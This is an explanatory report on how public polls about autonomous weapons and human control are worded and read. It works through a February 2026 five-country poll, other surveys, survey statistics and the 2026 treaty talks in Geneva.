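# Public support for human involvement in weapons decisions when machines are faster, and how question wording changes the answer

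## What these polls ask about, and the terms needed to read them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For more than a decade, pollsters in several countries have asked people whether they would accept such weapons and how much say a person should keep over each attack. Some pollsters also tell respondents that waiting for a person slows the response, which matters when a missile is seconds away, and ask whether they still want a person involved. Campaigners and governments use the answers in arguments over military policy and a possible treaty. Judging those uses requires some knowledge of both the weapons and how surveys work.

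### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above is close to the Pentagon's. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the current US directive, which defines such a system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". "Engage" is the military word for attack. Autonomous weapons differ from most others in that they select their targets.

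A weapon can be highly automated and still fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. A homing missile steers itself, but a person picks its target before launch. A remotely piloted drone may hold its height and course on autopilot while its crew, perhaps thousands of kilometres away, watch the video, choose what to hit and release the weapon. The same aircraft would become an autonomous weapon, without looking any different, if it had software to recognise targets and commanders let it strike what it recognised. Poll respondents therefore can't tell from the word "drone" alone whether a person or the machine chooses the target.

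Decision support is AI that identifies targets or suggests actions, which people then accept or reject. For example, a program might search satellite images and intercepted calls and produce a list of buildings. Officers then review the list, and a piloted aircraft carries out the strikes. No autonomous weapon takes part, although software did much of the work of finding the targets. A poll question about "AI in warfare" can cover both this case and self-directed drones.

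Diplomats have also struggled with the definition. Since the 2010s a UN-hosted Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva has discussed "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a week in 2025 in which one of the most debated matters was whether to add the verb "identify" to the chair's draft, which covered weapons that "select and engage" a target. A few delegations wanted the addition. Each added verb narrows the definition, because a weapon has to do everything listed to qualify. By December the experts had provisionally accepted a version with all three verbs, which appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

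### In, on and out of the loop

Officers and engineers describe the person's place relative to a "loop", the cycle of detecting, deciding and attacking. An air-defence battery can illustrate the different places a person can have. The battery guards an airfield and has a radar, a set of launchers and a cabin with one operator. The radar picks up a fast object heading for the runway, and the computer classifies it as a missile.

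With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. In a missile battery, for example, the computer shows an object on the operator's screen and recommends a shot, but the battery does not fire while the operator hesitates.

With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The screen may look the same as it does with a human in the loop, but if the operator hesitates, the shot goes ahead instead of being held. If the computer has mistaken an airliner for a missile, a slow operator saves the airliner only when the system needs approval to fire. If the object really is a missile, it hits the runway while a system with a human in the loop waits for that approval.

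When the human is out of the loop, either nobody is watching or nobody can intervene. The last human decision before the launch is to switch the battery on and set its limits, such as which part of the sky to cover and what speeds to treat as hostile.

These labels do not exactly match official language. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override, so a battery counts as one whether it has a human on the loop or nobody watching. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one. According to the article, people also use the various terms for human control interchangeably, which makes it unclear what any of them means in practice. Shortly before its 2023 update,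 US policy did not require a human in the loop and never used the phrase, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The battery is also an easy case for autonomy because its target is a machine and it has little time to respond. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to protect crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select people as targets. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision loosened the rules slightly by letting supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles skip the Pentagon's senior review, provided they fire at equipment and not at personnel. Someone who accepts a battery that shoots down missiles unaided may still oppose a weapon that seeks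 out soldiers.

### Why public opinion enters the argument

Governments cite public opinion on weapons, as on anything else, because they need votes, budgets and recruits. Campaigners for a ban, who have commissioned some of the polls, also have a legal reason to cite it.

The term "public conscience" comes from the Martens Clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. When the delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army, Martens proposed a statement that more general principles would still protect people in cases the written rules did not cover. Later treaties repeat the clause with small changes. In the modern wording, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause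 appears in the first Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions and in the preamble of the convention under which states are now discussing autonomous weapons.

Campaigners argue that the Martens Clause, which refers to public conscience, applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them. They cite polls in which large numbers of people object to machines deciding whom to kill, and conclude that such weapons offend public conscience and that states should prohibit them.

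Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. When the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in 1996, it called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. Russia had told the court that the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had made the clause redundant. Britain accepted that the clause still had force but argued that it could not make a weapon illegal without a rule of customary law. On the British view, a poll could at most encourage states to make a new rule.

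The step from polls to conscience is also weak because "conscience" suggests a moral judgement that a person has thought about and would stand by. A survey records what someone picked from a short list, often within seconds and about a weapon they had never considered before. If the answer changes when the pollster mentions speed or accuracy, it is hard to say which answer was the dictate of conscience. A poll can still be evidence of public conscience, and is probably better evidence than a minister's or campaigner's impression of public feeling. Its weight depends on how little the answers change with the wording.

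### Where the Geneva talks stand

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other arms through separate protocols. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In September 2026 the expert group finished a three-year mandate with an agreed report. The group's chair described the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report includes a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement so that their use complies with the law, and measures on risk and accountability. Austria told the meeting that the text was well below its expectations, after a few delegations had made last-minute changes. It asked for a negotiating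 mandate to meet "the expectations of the global community".

That step had wide support. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that in October Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed that states complete a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold counts as evidence of broad backing for international controls.

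The review conference, held from 16 to 21 November, ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will "elaborate" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only after the drafting whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

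Løvold (2026), who firmly supports a treaty, describes the last night of drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference's Swiss president defended the result as a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

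At the September meeting, Austria said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Russia, which opposes new restrictions, also called human control important, but said each state should choose the form and method of that control. Both governments could therefore welcome a poll in which most people say they want "human control". To tell the two positions apart, a pollster would have to ask what the human must be able to do and whether a treaty should require it.

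### Survey terms

A poll can measure a country's opinion only if it uses a representative sample, a group of respondents whose make-up matches the population's. The classic method is to select people at random, so that everyone has a known chance of being chosen. Many pollsters now recruit from online panels of volunteers, set quotas for age, sex and region, and weight the results afterwards. If young adults are 30 percent of the population but only 20 percent of the respondents, each young respondent counts one and a half times. Weighting corrects for imbalances in the characteristics the pollster has measured, but people who join online panels may still think differently about weapons from otherwise similar people who don't.

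Even a perfect random sample will miss the true figure by a little, through the luck of the draw. The margin of error states how large that miss is likely to be:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the share of respondents giving an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the typical size of the chance error. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the distance the range extends on either side of p. If the poll were repeated with many new samples, about 95 in 100 of these ranges would contain the true share.

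If half of 2,000 respondents choose an answer, p(1−p) is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.000125, whose square root is about 0.0112, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives about 0.022. The margin is therefore about 2.2 percentage points either way, so the poll is consistent with a true figure between roughly 48 and 52 percent.

The margin is widest when a result is 50 percent. At 80 percent, with the same 2,000 people, it is about 1.8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents. For a subgroup, n is the size of the subgroup, so the margin for 500 people under 35 within that poll is about 4.4 points. Weighting usually widens these margins somewhat, and the formula is only a rough guide for volunteer panels because they are not random samples.

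The formula also doesn't account for how the question affects answers. Framing, the choice of facts, labels and comparisons in a question, can shift a result by far more than 2 points, however large the sample. So can acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with any statement they are shown.

Pollsters can measure such effects with a split-ballot experiment, in which they divide the sample at random and give each group a different wording. One half might read that the air-defence battery "fires automatically", the other that it "fires automatically while an operator watches". Because the groups are random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the wording. Measuring that difference takes more people than measuring a single figure equally precisely. With 1,000 people in each half and answers near 50 percent, each half has a margin of error of about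 3.1 points, but the difference between them has a margin of about 4.4. A 3-point gap could therefore easily be due to chance.

A trade-off question makes respondents choose between two goods, such as speed and human control. An example from missile defense is "Should the battery wait for an operator's approval, even if some missiles get through?" Almost everyone would like both human approval and protection from the missiles, so asking about each separately would hide the conflict. Answers still depend on how the question describes the loss. More people may support waiting for approval if the question says "some missiles" than if it says "one missile in ten".

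A double-barrelled question asks about two or more things at once, so the answer cannot be matched to any one of them. An example is "Should the battery wait for an operator's approval and explain why it chose the target?" A respondent who cares a great deal about the approval and nothing about the explanation has to give one answer to both. A trade-off question has the same fault when one of its options combines two advantages, because the pollster learns how many people chose that option but not which advantage they chose it for.

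## Reading the main result: the five-country poll of February 2026

Between 6 and 9 February 2026, the London polling company Public First surveyed about 2,000 adults in each of five countries (the US, Canada, the UK, France and Germany) for the news organisation POLITICO. The survey dealt mostly with defence and the risk of war. One question offered a choice between AI in weapons and human control. In Germany, 47 percent preferred human control and 33 percent preferred AI even if its decision-making was not fully transparent. In the other four countries, 52 to 57 percent preferred human control and at most 22 percent preferred AI.

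### Where the figures come from

The figures appear in Torre News' *One in three Germans in favor of AI-controlled killer bots* (2026), an unsigned news story. An opinion piece, Modern Diplomacy's *Why is Germany Rearming, Again?* (2026), repeats most of them but puts German support for human control only at "less than half", so the news story is the only source for the 47 percent. Several sentences in the two pieces are nearly identical, so the opinion piece is weak independent confirmation of the other figures. Both give separate figures only for Germany, and neither prints the question or the list of answers, so the exact wording is unconfirmed.

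Public First offers its tables for download on the page *New Polling for POLITICO* (Walkden, 2026). Anyone citing the result should take the question, the answer options and each country's figures from those tables. The reported percentages are enough to calculate the leads and gaps, but not to explain why people answered as they did, because that depends on the wording they read.

Quoting figures second-hand also introduces errors. Both pieces mention a 2021 German poll, but the share approving of autonomous weapons is 19 percent in one and 21 percent in the other.

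The two pieces are ambiguous about the sample size. Both refer to at least 2,000 respondents from Germany "as well as" the other countries, which could mean 2,000 people in total, or about 400 per country. With 400 Germans, the margin of error on 47 percent would be 4.9 points, too wide to tell whether support for human control was below half. But Politis' *Politico Poll*, a summary in the Cypriot press, reports 2,000 respondents in each country, and Walkden reports 2,042 for the UK, so the German margin is about 2.2 points.

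The UK survey was online, and Public First weighted it by region, social grade (a British classification based on occupation) and "interlocking" age and gender. Interlocking means the pollster matched combinations, such as women aged 18 to 24, to their share of the population. Matching age and gender separately could leave too few young women and too many young men, even when the totals for each age group and gender were right.

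The table gives the reported shares. The last two columns are calculated from those shares, so rounding could shift any of their values by about a percentage point.

| | Human control | AI in weapons | Chose neither | Human control among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 47% | 33% | 20% | 59% |
| Each of the other four | 52–57% | at most 22% | at least 21% | at least 70% |

### Minority, plurality or majority

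A majority is more than half of a group, a minority is less than half, and a plurality is the largest share when no answer reaches half. Human control was the plurality answer in Germany, which means it was the most popular answer but a minority chose it. A campaigner who writes that Germans prefer human control and an arms manufacturer who writes that fewer than half of them do would both be telling the truth.

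The 47 percent of Germans who wanted human control become a majority if the pollster leaves out the people who chose neither answer. Since 80 percent of Germans picked one of the two answers, 59 percent of those who chose (47 divided by 80) wanted human control and 41 percent wanted AI. The 59 percent figure is correct as long as the writer says that it describes only those who chose, not all Germans.

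Leaving people out also assumes that they would have divided in the same proportions as the rest if pressed. The coverage doesn't explain who the missing 20 percent were. They may have answered "don't know" because they had no view, or picked a middle option because they had thought about it and wanted some of each.

Support for human control would have been between 47 and 67 percent, depending on how the remaining 20 percent divided. If all of that 20 percent had gone to AI, AI would have won by 53 to 47. But human control needed only 3 of those 20 points to reach half, while AI needed 17, so human control would have kept its lead under most ways of dividing the remainder.

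Sampling error changes little for Germany. With a margin of 2.2 points, the range around 47 percent runs from about 45 to 49, which is below half. Weighting would have to widen the margin by more than a third to bring 50 percent within it. The lead over AI is 14 points, and its margin needs a different formula, because both shares come from the same people and a respondent who switches sides changes the lead twice:

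margin of the lead = 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

With a = 0.47, b = 0.33 and n = 2,000, the margin is about 3.9 points. The true lead in Germany is therefore likely between 10 and 18 points, so sampling error is very unlikely to account for the plurality.

Among the other four countries, the one at 57 percent has a clear majority. The one at 52 percent is less certain, because sampling error gives it a range from just under 50 to about 54 percent, and weighting probably widens that a little. "A majority in four of five countries" describes the respondents correctly, but at least one of those majorities could be due to who happened to be sampled.

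### How far Germany stands apart

The gap between 33 percent in Germany and 22 percent in the next-highest country is too large to be chance. For two separate samples of 2,000, the margin on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67/2,000 + 0.22 × 0.78/2,000) = 0.027

That is 2.7 points, so the true gap probably lies between 8 and 14. The other three countries were at 22 percent or lower, and the gap between Germany and each of them is at least as large.

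Germany differs less from the other countries on human control. The nearest country is 5 points higher, and the margin of error on that difference is about 3.1 points. The gap is probably real, but modest extra error from weighting or the online panels could account for much of it.

Part of the German result may come from people's readiness to pick a side. If the country with 52 percent for human control was also the one with 22 percent for AI, then 26 percent there chose neither, compared with 20 percent in Germany. Germany's 11 extra points for AI would be matched by 5 fewer points for human control and 6 fewer for neither, so slightly more than half of the difference would come from fewer Germans declining to choose. The full country figures are needed to check whether the 52 and 22 percent belong to the same country.

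Among people who picked a side, 59 percent in Germany and at least 70 percent in each of the other four countries chose human control. Counting only these people gives human control a majority in Germany, but it also widens the gap between Germany and the other countries from between 5 and 10 points to at least 11. Comparing Germany's recalculated figure with the other countries' original figures would wrongly make Germany look like the country with the most support for human control.

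### What the question combines

As the press describes them, the two answers differ in at least two ways. One involves AI systems in weapons whose decision-making is not fully transparent, while the other involves humans who remain in control. Choosing the second both avoids the opacity and keeps the human, so the 47 percent could include people with quite different objections. Human control would probably have been the choice of someone who wants a person to approve every attack, however well the machine's decisions can be explained, and also of someone who would let a machine decide as long as investigators could later reconstruct what it did.

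How Germans would answer about a transparent system depends heavily on how many of the 47 percent who chose human control objected only to the AI's opacity. If 8 of the 47 points came from such people, they would switch to an AI whose reasoning anyone could check, and AI would lead by 41 to 39. If only 2 points did, human control would still lead by 45 to 35. The poll would produce the same 47 percent in both cases. Separating objections to opacity from objections to the lack of human control takes an experiment that varies transparency and human control independently.

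Speed may be a third element, though neither Torre News nor Modern Diplomacy mentions it when describing the question. Unless the tables show that respondents read something about a faster machine, this poll isn't evidence that people want a human involved even when that takes longer. If the question did mention speed, the answers are even harder to interpret, because people who chose AI may have been responding to the promised advantage, while those who chose human control may not have believed it.

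The 33 percent is just as hard to interpret. The reported answer accepts AI "even if" the process is not transparent, which suggests that more people might accept AI in weapons without that concession. But "AI systems in weapons" could cover both self-directed drones and decision support. Respondents who pictured decision support may have seen a conflict with human control only because the poll presented the two as alternatives. The published percentages don't show how many of the 33 percent would accept an autonomous weapon.

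Another part of the same survey shows how much support can fall when a question includes a concession. According to Politis, majorities in France, Germany, the UK and Canada thought their country should spend more on defence. When the pollster spelled out trade-offs such as higher taxes, more borrowing or cuts elsewhere, support was 28 percent in France and 24 percent in Germany. Someone could quote either result as "public support for defence spending". In the press reports, the AI question appears only with a concession, so there is no baseline to compare it with.

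### How the press retold it

Torre News describes the same 33 percent of Germans in three ways. In the headline, they are in favour of "AI-controlled killer bots". In the opening sentence, they favour "autonomous AI-powered weapons systems" in place of human decision makers. In the middle of the story, which has the most careful description, they would prefer AI systems in weapons even without full transparency.

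Each step adds something. "Autonomous" commits respondents to one kind of weapon, while the careful version is compatible with several arrangements. "In favor of" turns a preference between two options into approval, but someone who dislikes both options can still prefer one. Respondents are unlikely to have seen the label "killer bots", and many might have rejected the answer if they had.

Modern Diplomacy goes further, reporting that roughly a third of Germans "embrace" autonomous weapons and that many appear willing to deploy "nontransparent, human-free AI". This wording turns a process that was not *entirely* transparent into one with no transparency, and it removes human involvement. Respondents may have accepted such a process, but the careful version of the answer does not establish that they did.

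Human control was the leading answer in all five countries, with 47 percent in Germany and between 52 and 57 percent in the other four. The simple average of the five is between 52 and 54 percent, so the news story's summary line, that less than half of the respondents think humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, is wrong for the poll as a whole. It holds for Germany, if the answer was about such decisions at all. The line also omits that human control led in every country.

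Torre News used a looser standard in another story that day. *Populations in key NATO nations balk at sacrifices for military spending* (2026) says that majorities in four of the five countries thought the world was becoming more dangerous and expected a third world war within five years. The claim about war cannot be right, because *US, UK, French citizens see World War III coming*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, puts the highest share expecting one at 46 percent, in the US, where 25 percent disagreed. Torre News therefore treated 46 percent as a majority in this story, but described 47 percent as "less than half" in its story about human control, which was based on the same survey. The Polish public broadcaster Polskie Radio also wrote of a majority expecting war. TASS used the accurate term, "relative majority", meaning a plurality.

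Torre News also suggests that the result could mark a major shift in German opinion since the 2021 poll. But that poll measured approval of autonomous weapons, while the 2026 poll reportedly offered a choice between AI and human control, so much of the rise from 19 to 33 percent may come from the change in the question. By contrast, *Germans support new technologies and discover the benefits of AI*, from acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering, reports that three in five Germans reject using AI to control autonomous weapons.

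A headline that stayed within the reported figures might be "Germans prefer human control of weapons to AI by 47 percent to 33". It is less striking than the one about killer bots, but it gives both shares, so readers can see that a fifth of respondents are in neither group. It also doesn't attribute to respondents a view on a particular kind of weapon.

### Whether Public First asked again in April

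Public First surveyed the same five countries on defence in April 2026, again with a little over 2,000 adults in each. Kakkad (2026), in *New Polling on Defence*, notes that the company repeated a number of questions from its previous defence poll to track changes over time, but does not list them. The press release for the April poll, Public First's *British negative views of US soar in wake of Trump's war* (2026), contains no result on AI in weapons. Pollsters often leave questions out of press releases, so the question on AI in weapons may still have been repeated, and the April tables would show whether it was.

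A repeat would be useful mainly for Germany. With 2,082 Germans surveyed in April, a change of about 3 points from 33 percent in the share choosing AI would be unlikely to be due to chance. The cause of any change would be harder to identify, because much of the April survey was about the US war in Iran, and news from that war could have changed how people thought about weapons of every kind.

The April release does include a similar question. Public First asked people to choose between European military technology, "even if it takes longer or costs more", and cheaper or faster purchases from the US. Germans chose Europe by 60 percent to 20, and Britons by 46 to 31. This question is double-barrelled too. A German who would wait longer for a European missile but would not pay more for it has no answer that fits, and we cannot tell how many of the 60 percent would accept delay and how many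 would accept higher costs.

Those results also help interpret the unexplained fifth of Germans in the February poll. When asked about buying from Europe or the US, 20 percent of respondents in both Germany and Canada chose neither side, as did 23 percent in both France and the UK. A remainder of about a fifth therefore looks ordinary for this pollster's two-sided defence questions and doesn't suggest that AI in weapons left Germans unusually puzzled.

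## Checking which weapon and which human role the question describes

As the press reported it, the February question did not distinguish decision support from autonomous weapons. People rate the two differently even when a question mentions no trade-off. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measured the differences in nine countries, including four of the five that Public First polled.

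### Six military uses of AI

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each country through its online panel between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. The researchers preregistered the study by filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, so readers can tell the planned tests from those the researchers thought of after seeing the answers.

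Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), or chose "cannot assess". Three of the uses involve lethal force. Respondents did not see the column headings, which are the researchers' categories. Quotation marks show the original wording.

| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | The armed forces use AI to study satellite images and "identify enemy supply routes" | Working from current combat information, AI systems "recommend safe evacuation routes" | AI "controls drones that specifically disrupt enemy communications" |
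| Lethal | AI helps to find "potential targets for future air strikes" | During combat, AI uses real-time data to "make suggestions for attack options" | An AI-controlled defence system automatically "detects and destroys enemy units", and does so "without human intervention" |

The next table gives the mean ratings. The drop in the last column is the difference between the attack-options and automatic-defence ratings, and the bottom row is a simple average of the nine countries.

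| | Satellite images | Evacuation routes | Jamming drones | Air-strike targets | Attack options | Automatic defence | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 0.65 |
| UK | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 0.56 |
| US | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 0.52 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 0.51 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 0.42 |
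| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 0.36 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 0.28 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 0.25 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 0.22 |
| Average | 5.27 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.05 | 4.92 | 4.51 | 0.42 |

Automatic defence had the lowest rating in every country. On average, the other five uses were rated within 0.35 points of each other, and automatic defence was 0.42 below the lowest of them. Chance does not explain even the smallest drop, which was 0.22 in Taiwan. The margin of error for that drop would be about 0.12 if the two ratings came from separate samples, and it is probably narrower because the same people gave both.

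Lethal uses also get lower ratings than the matching non-lethal ones, and the gap is larger when the AI is in control. It averages about 0.2 points when the AI analyses or advises, and about 0.6 when the AI controls the drones or the defence system.

The midpoint of a seven-point scale is 4, although the paper at one point gives it as 3.5. Only the British rating of automatic defence is below 4, and its margin of error is about 0.14, so the true figure could be at the midpoint. In the other eight countries, the average respondent found a system that destroys enemy units by itself slightly more appropriate than inappropriate. Yet polls that ask whether people support or oppose autonomous weapons, such as those Ipsos ran for campaigners, have found majorities against. Possible reasons are that "appropriate" is a milder word than "support" and that a defence system sounds less threatening than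 a weapon.

Means also don't show how the answers are spread. The drop of 0.65 in Germany's mean rating could come from 65 percent of respondents lowering their rating by one point, or from 13 percent lowering theirs from 6 to 1. A campaigner looking for firm objectors would find far more of them in the second case.

In France, 28.5 percent of respondents rated none of the six uses, choosing "cannot assess" instead, compared with 6.6 percent in China. Across the nine countries, people who rated nothing were more likely to be women, older or less educated. They tended to see fewer benefits in AI and to object more strongly to machines making life-and-death decisions. Leaving these people out of the means probably overstates acceptance somewhat.

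### What the drop measures

The drop of 0.42 doesn't cleanly measure what people think about removing the human, because the attack-options item doesn't mention anyone approving an attack. The item is categorized as "human in the loop", but respondents had to assume for themselves that a human was involved. In the terms used here, both that item and the one about evacuation routes describe decision support.

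The question about automatic defence differs from the one about attack options in three ways. The AI destroys targets instead of suggesting options, the human role is explicitly absent rather than unstated, and the setting is defensive. The defensive setting may have kept the rating up, which is why Jungherr and colleagues call their wording conservative.

The non-lethal items have a similar problem. Respondents read only that an AI system "controls" the jamming drones, and they could easily have pictured an operator watching. So although the drones were rated only 0.06 points below evacuation routes, this may not mean that people hardly mind autonomy when nobody dies.

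In the same survey, respondents strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, averaging 6.17 out of 7 in Germany and 6.05 in the US. Yet automatic defence, which appears to break that rule, averaged 4.15 in Germany and 4.31 in the US. Some respondents may have pictured "enemy units" as vehicles with nobody inside, and a general tendency to agree with survey statements may also have raised agreement with the principle. A pollster who asked only about the principle would report strong opposition to machines deciding alone, while one who asked only about the defence system would report mild acceptance.

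### Who gives higher ratings

The researchers used a regression to estimate how ratings vary with each attitude among people who are alike on the other measures. One of these attitudes is hawkishness, which here means readiness to see military force as legitimate or necessary. The researchers measured each attitude on a seven-point scale built from several statements, and each coefficient is the average difference in rating per extra point on that scale.

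| | All six uses | Automatic defence only |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits of AI | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Hawkishness | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Perceived risks of AI | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.01 | −0.13 |

Perceived benefits of AI have by far the strongest link to ratings of military AI. The scale for perceived benefits uses statements about civilian life, such as whether AI will bring economic growth or help governments manage crises. Two people who differ by two points on that scale differ by about 0.9 in their average rating of military AI.

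Principled opposition has almost no link (−0.01) with the average of the six uses, perhaps because someone who objects to machines deciding whom to kill may still accept software that studies satellite images. When the researchers analysed automatic defence by itself, a test they had not preregistered, they found the expected negative link. The −0.01 is therefore not good evidence that people don't care about human control.

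The researchers expected people who see more risk in AI to be less supportive, but found the opposite. They suggest that some respondents think a dangerous technology is one their own military must have. Others may regard AI as powerful, and so rate both its risks and its uses highly. Acquiescence could also contribute, since people who tend to pick high numbers would score high on benefits, risks and appropriateness alike. The same tendency would hide part of any negative link with principled opposition, because agreeing with any of the three statements on that scale counts as opposition.

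The survey measured everything at one time, so the coefficients describe who gives higher ratings but not what would change a rating. Good experiences with AI at work might make people more accepting of it in the army. But supporters of a strong military might also think well of AI because they expect it to strengthen the military, or a general enthusiasm for technology might produce both attitudes. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that everyday experience of AI could matter more than fear of killer robots. Testing that would take an experiment or repeated interviews with the same people.

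The comparison between the six uses is more reliable because the respondents were largely the same people each time. Attributing the drop to any single phrase would still require a split-ballot experiment.

Only about 5 percent of the variation in the average ratings is between countries, and the rest is between people in the same country. Some correlations do vary by country. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive of military AI.

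### Comparing a pilot with a program

An American experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, came closer to isolating the human role. The 999 adults who took part in June 2022 read about a UN-mandated force in Nigeria that had learned of a suspected insurgent training camp in a village. The commander could send a drone with a remote human pilot "who decides which target to hit with the missile", or one with a computer program that, once activated, made that decision "without further human input". They also read that either drone might mistake civilians for targets.

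In the group that read nothing more about errors or responsibility, 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone. The group had about 200 members, so the margin of error is about 3.5 points, which is far too small to change the conclusion.

Both drones had the same mission, and the text distinguished them only by who chose the target. Respondents may still have assumed other differences, such as a higher error rate for the computer. The scenario gave this group no reason to choose the program, so respondents with even a slight preference for a human would have chosen the pilot. The 93 percent preference for the pilot therefore doesn't mean that 93 percent oppose autonomous weapons.

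A Japanese survey shows how much answers depend on the alternative to autonomous weapons. In *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, Arai and Matsumoto (2023) analysed answers from 445 people who had passed checks on attention and understanding. Respondents imagined leading a country at war. Sending soldiers into a city would cause 10 casualties on their own side and 200 on the other, half of them civilians. Using autonomous weapons would cause none on their own side and 100 on the other. In this case, 48.8 percent would use the weapons, 24 percent would not, and the rest found it hard to decide.

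When the same people considered the scenario with remote-controlled weapons instead of autonomous ones, 57.1 percent would use them. When the country was Japan defending itself, 58.4 percent would use autonomous weapons. Arai and Matsumoto do not report either difference from 48.8 percent as significant. But both exceed the margin of about 6.5 points that the usual formula gives for two separate samples of 445, so they are at least weak evidence that the human role and the purpose matter.

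The gap between 7 percent and 48.8 percent partly reflects different countries, samples and scenarios. But the Americans could choose the same strike with a human pilot, while the Japanese respondents' alternative was a battle with more than twice the casualties. Someone who wants a person to choose every target might still prefer an autonomous weapon to that battle. So the 48.8 percent figure is a poor measure of how many people would remove the human if keeping one did not mean more casualties.

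### Changing the label

Critics have accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, of using its name to frighten people. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested that claim in an online YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans a few weeks after the campaign's launch.

*US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports a survey that asked how people felt about the trend towards using weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". Respondents were first reminded that a human controls today's drones from a distance. In all, 55 percent were opposed (39 percent strongly and 16 percent somewhat), 26 percent were in favour and 18 percent were not sure. A second question described a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to take a life. Of those asked,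 53 percent supported the campaign, 19 percent opposed it and 28 percent were not sure.

Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Some who clicked "not sure" leaned against the weapons, according to Duck of Minerva's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons?* (2013). One wrote that it "sounds like something I would oppose". Carpenter reports in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* that many who were somewhat in favour attached conditions, such as sparing innocent women and children. People who answered "somewhat favour" may therefore have been approving of a more accurate weapon than the one the question described.

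To test the labels, Carpenter asked half the sample about "robotic weapons" and the other half about "lethal robots". In the question on the treaty, half read about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and half read the campaign's real name. Carpenter wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the labels made almost no difference, and that any difference was within the margin of error.

However, with 500 people per label, the margin of error on a difference between labels is about 6 points, or about 7 if it widens in proportion to the survey's published margin of 3.6. The test could rule out a large effect, but it could have missed a shift of 4 or 5 points.

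The labels were also quite similar. "Robotic weapons" is not a reassuring phrase, and both groups had just read that no human would be in the loop. "Killer robots" appeared only in the name of the campaign, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to a question that called the weapons themselves "killer robots" throughout.

In the university's press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), Carpenter concluded that "people are scared by the idea of removing humans from the loop", not simply by the label. The survey supports the claim about the label better than the one about the loop, because every version of the question removed the human, leaving no comparison group with a human in the loop. The release also reports 73 percent opposition among active-duty troops, but a general sample of 1,000 Americans would normally include only a few of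 them.

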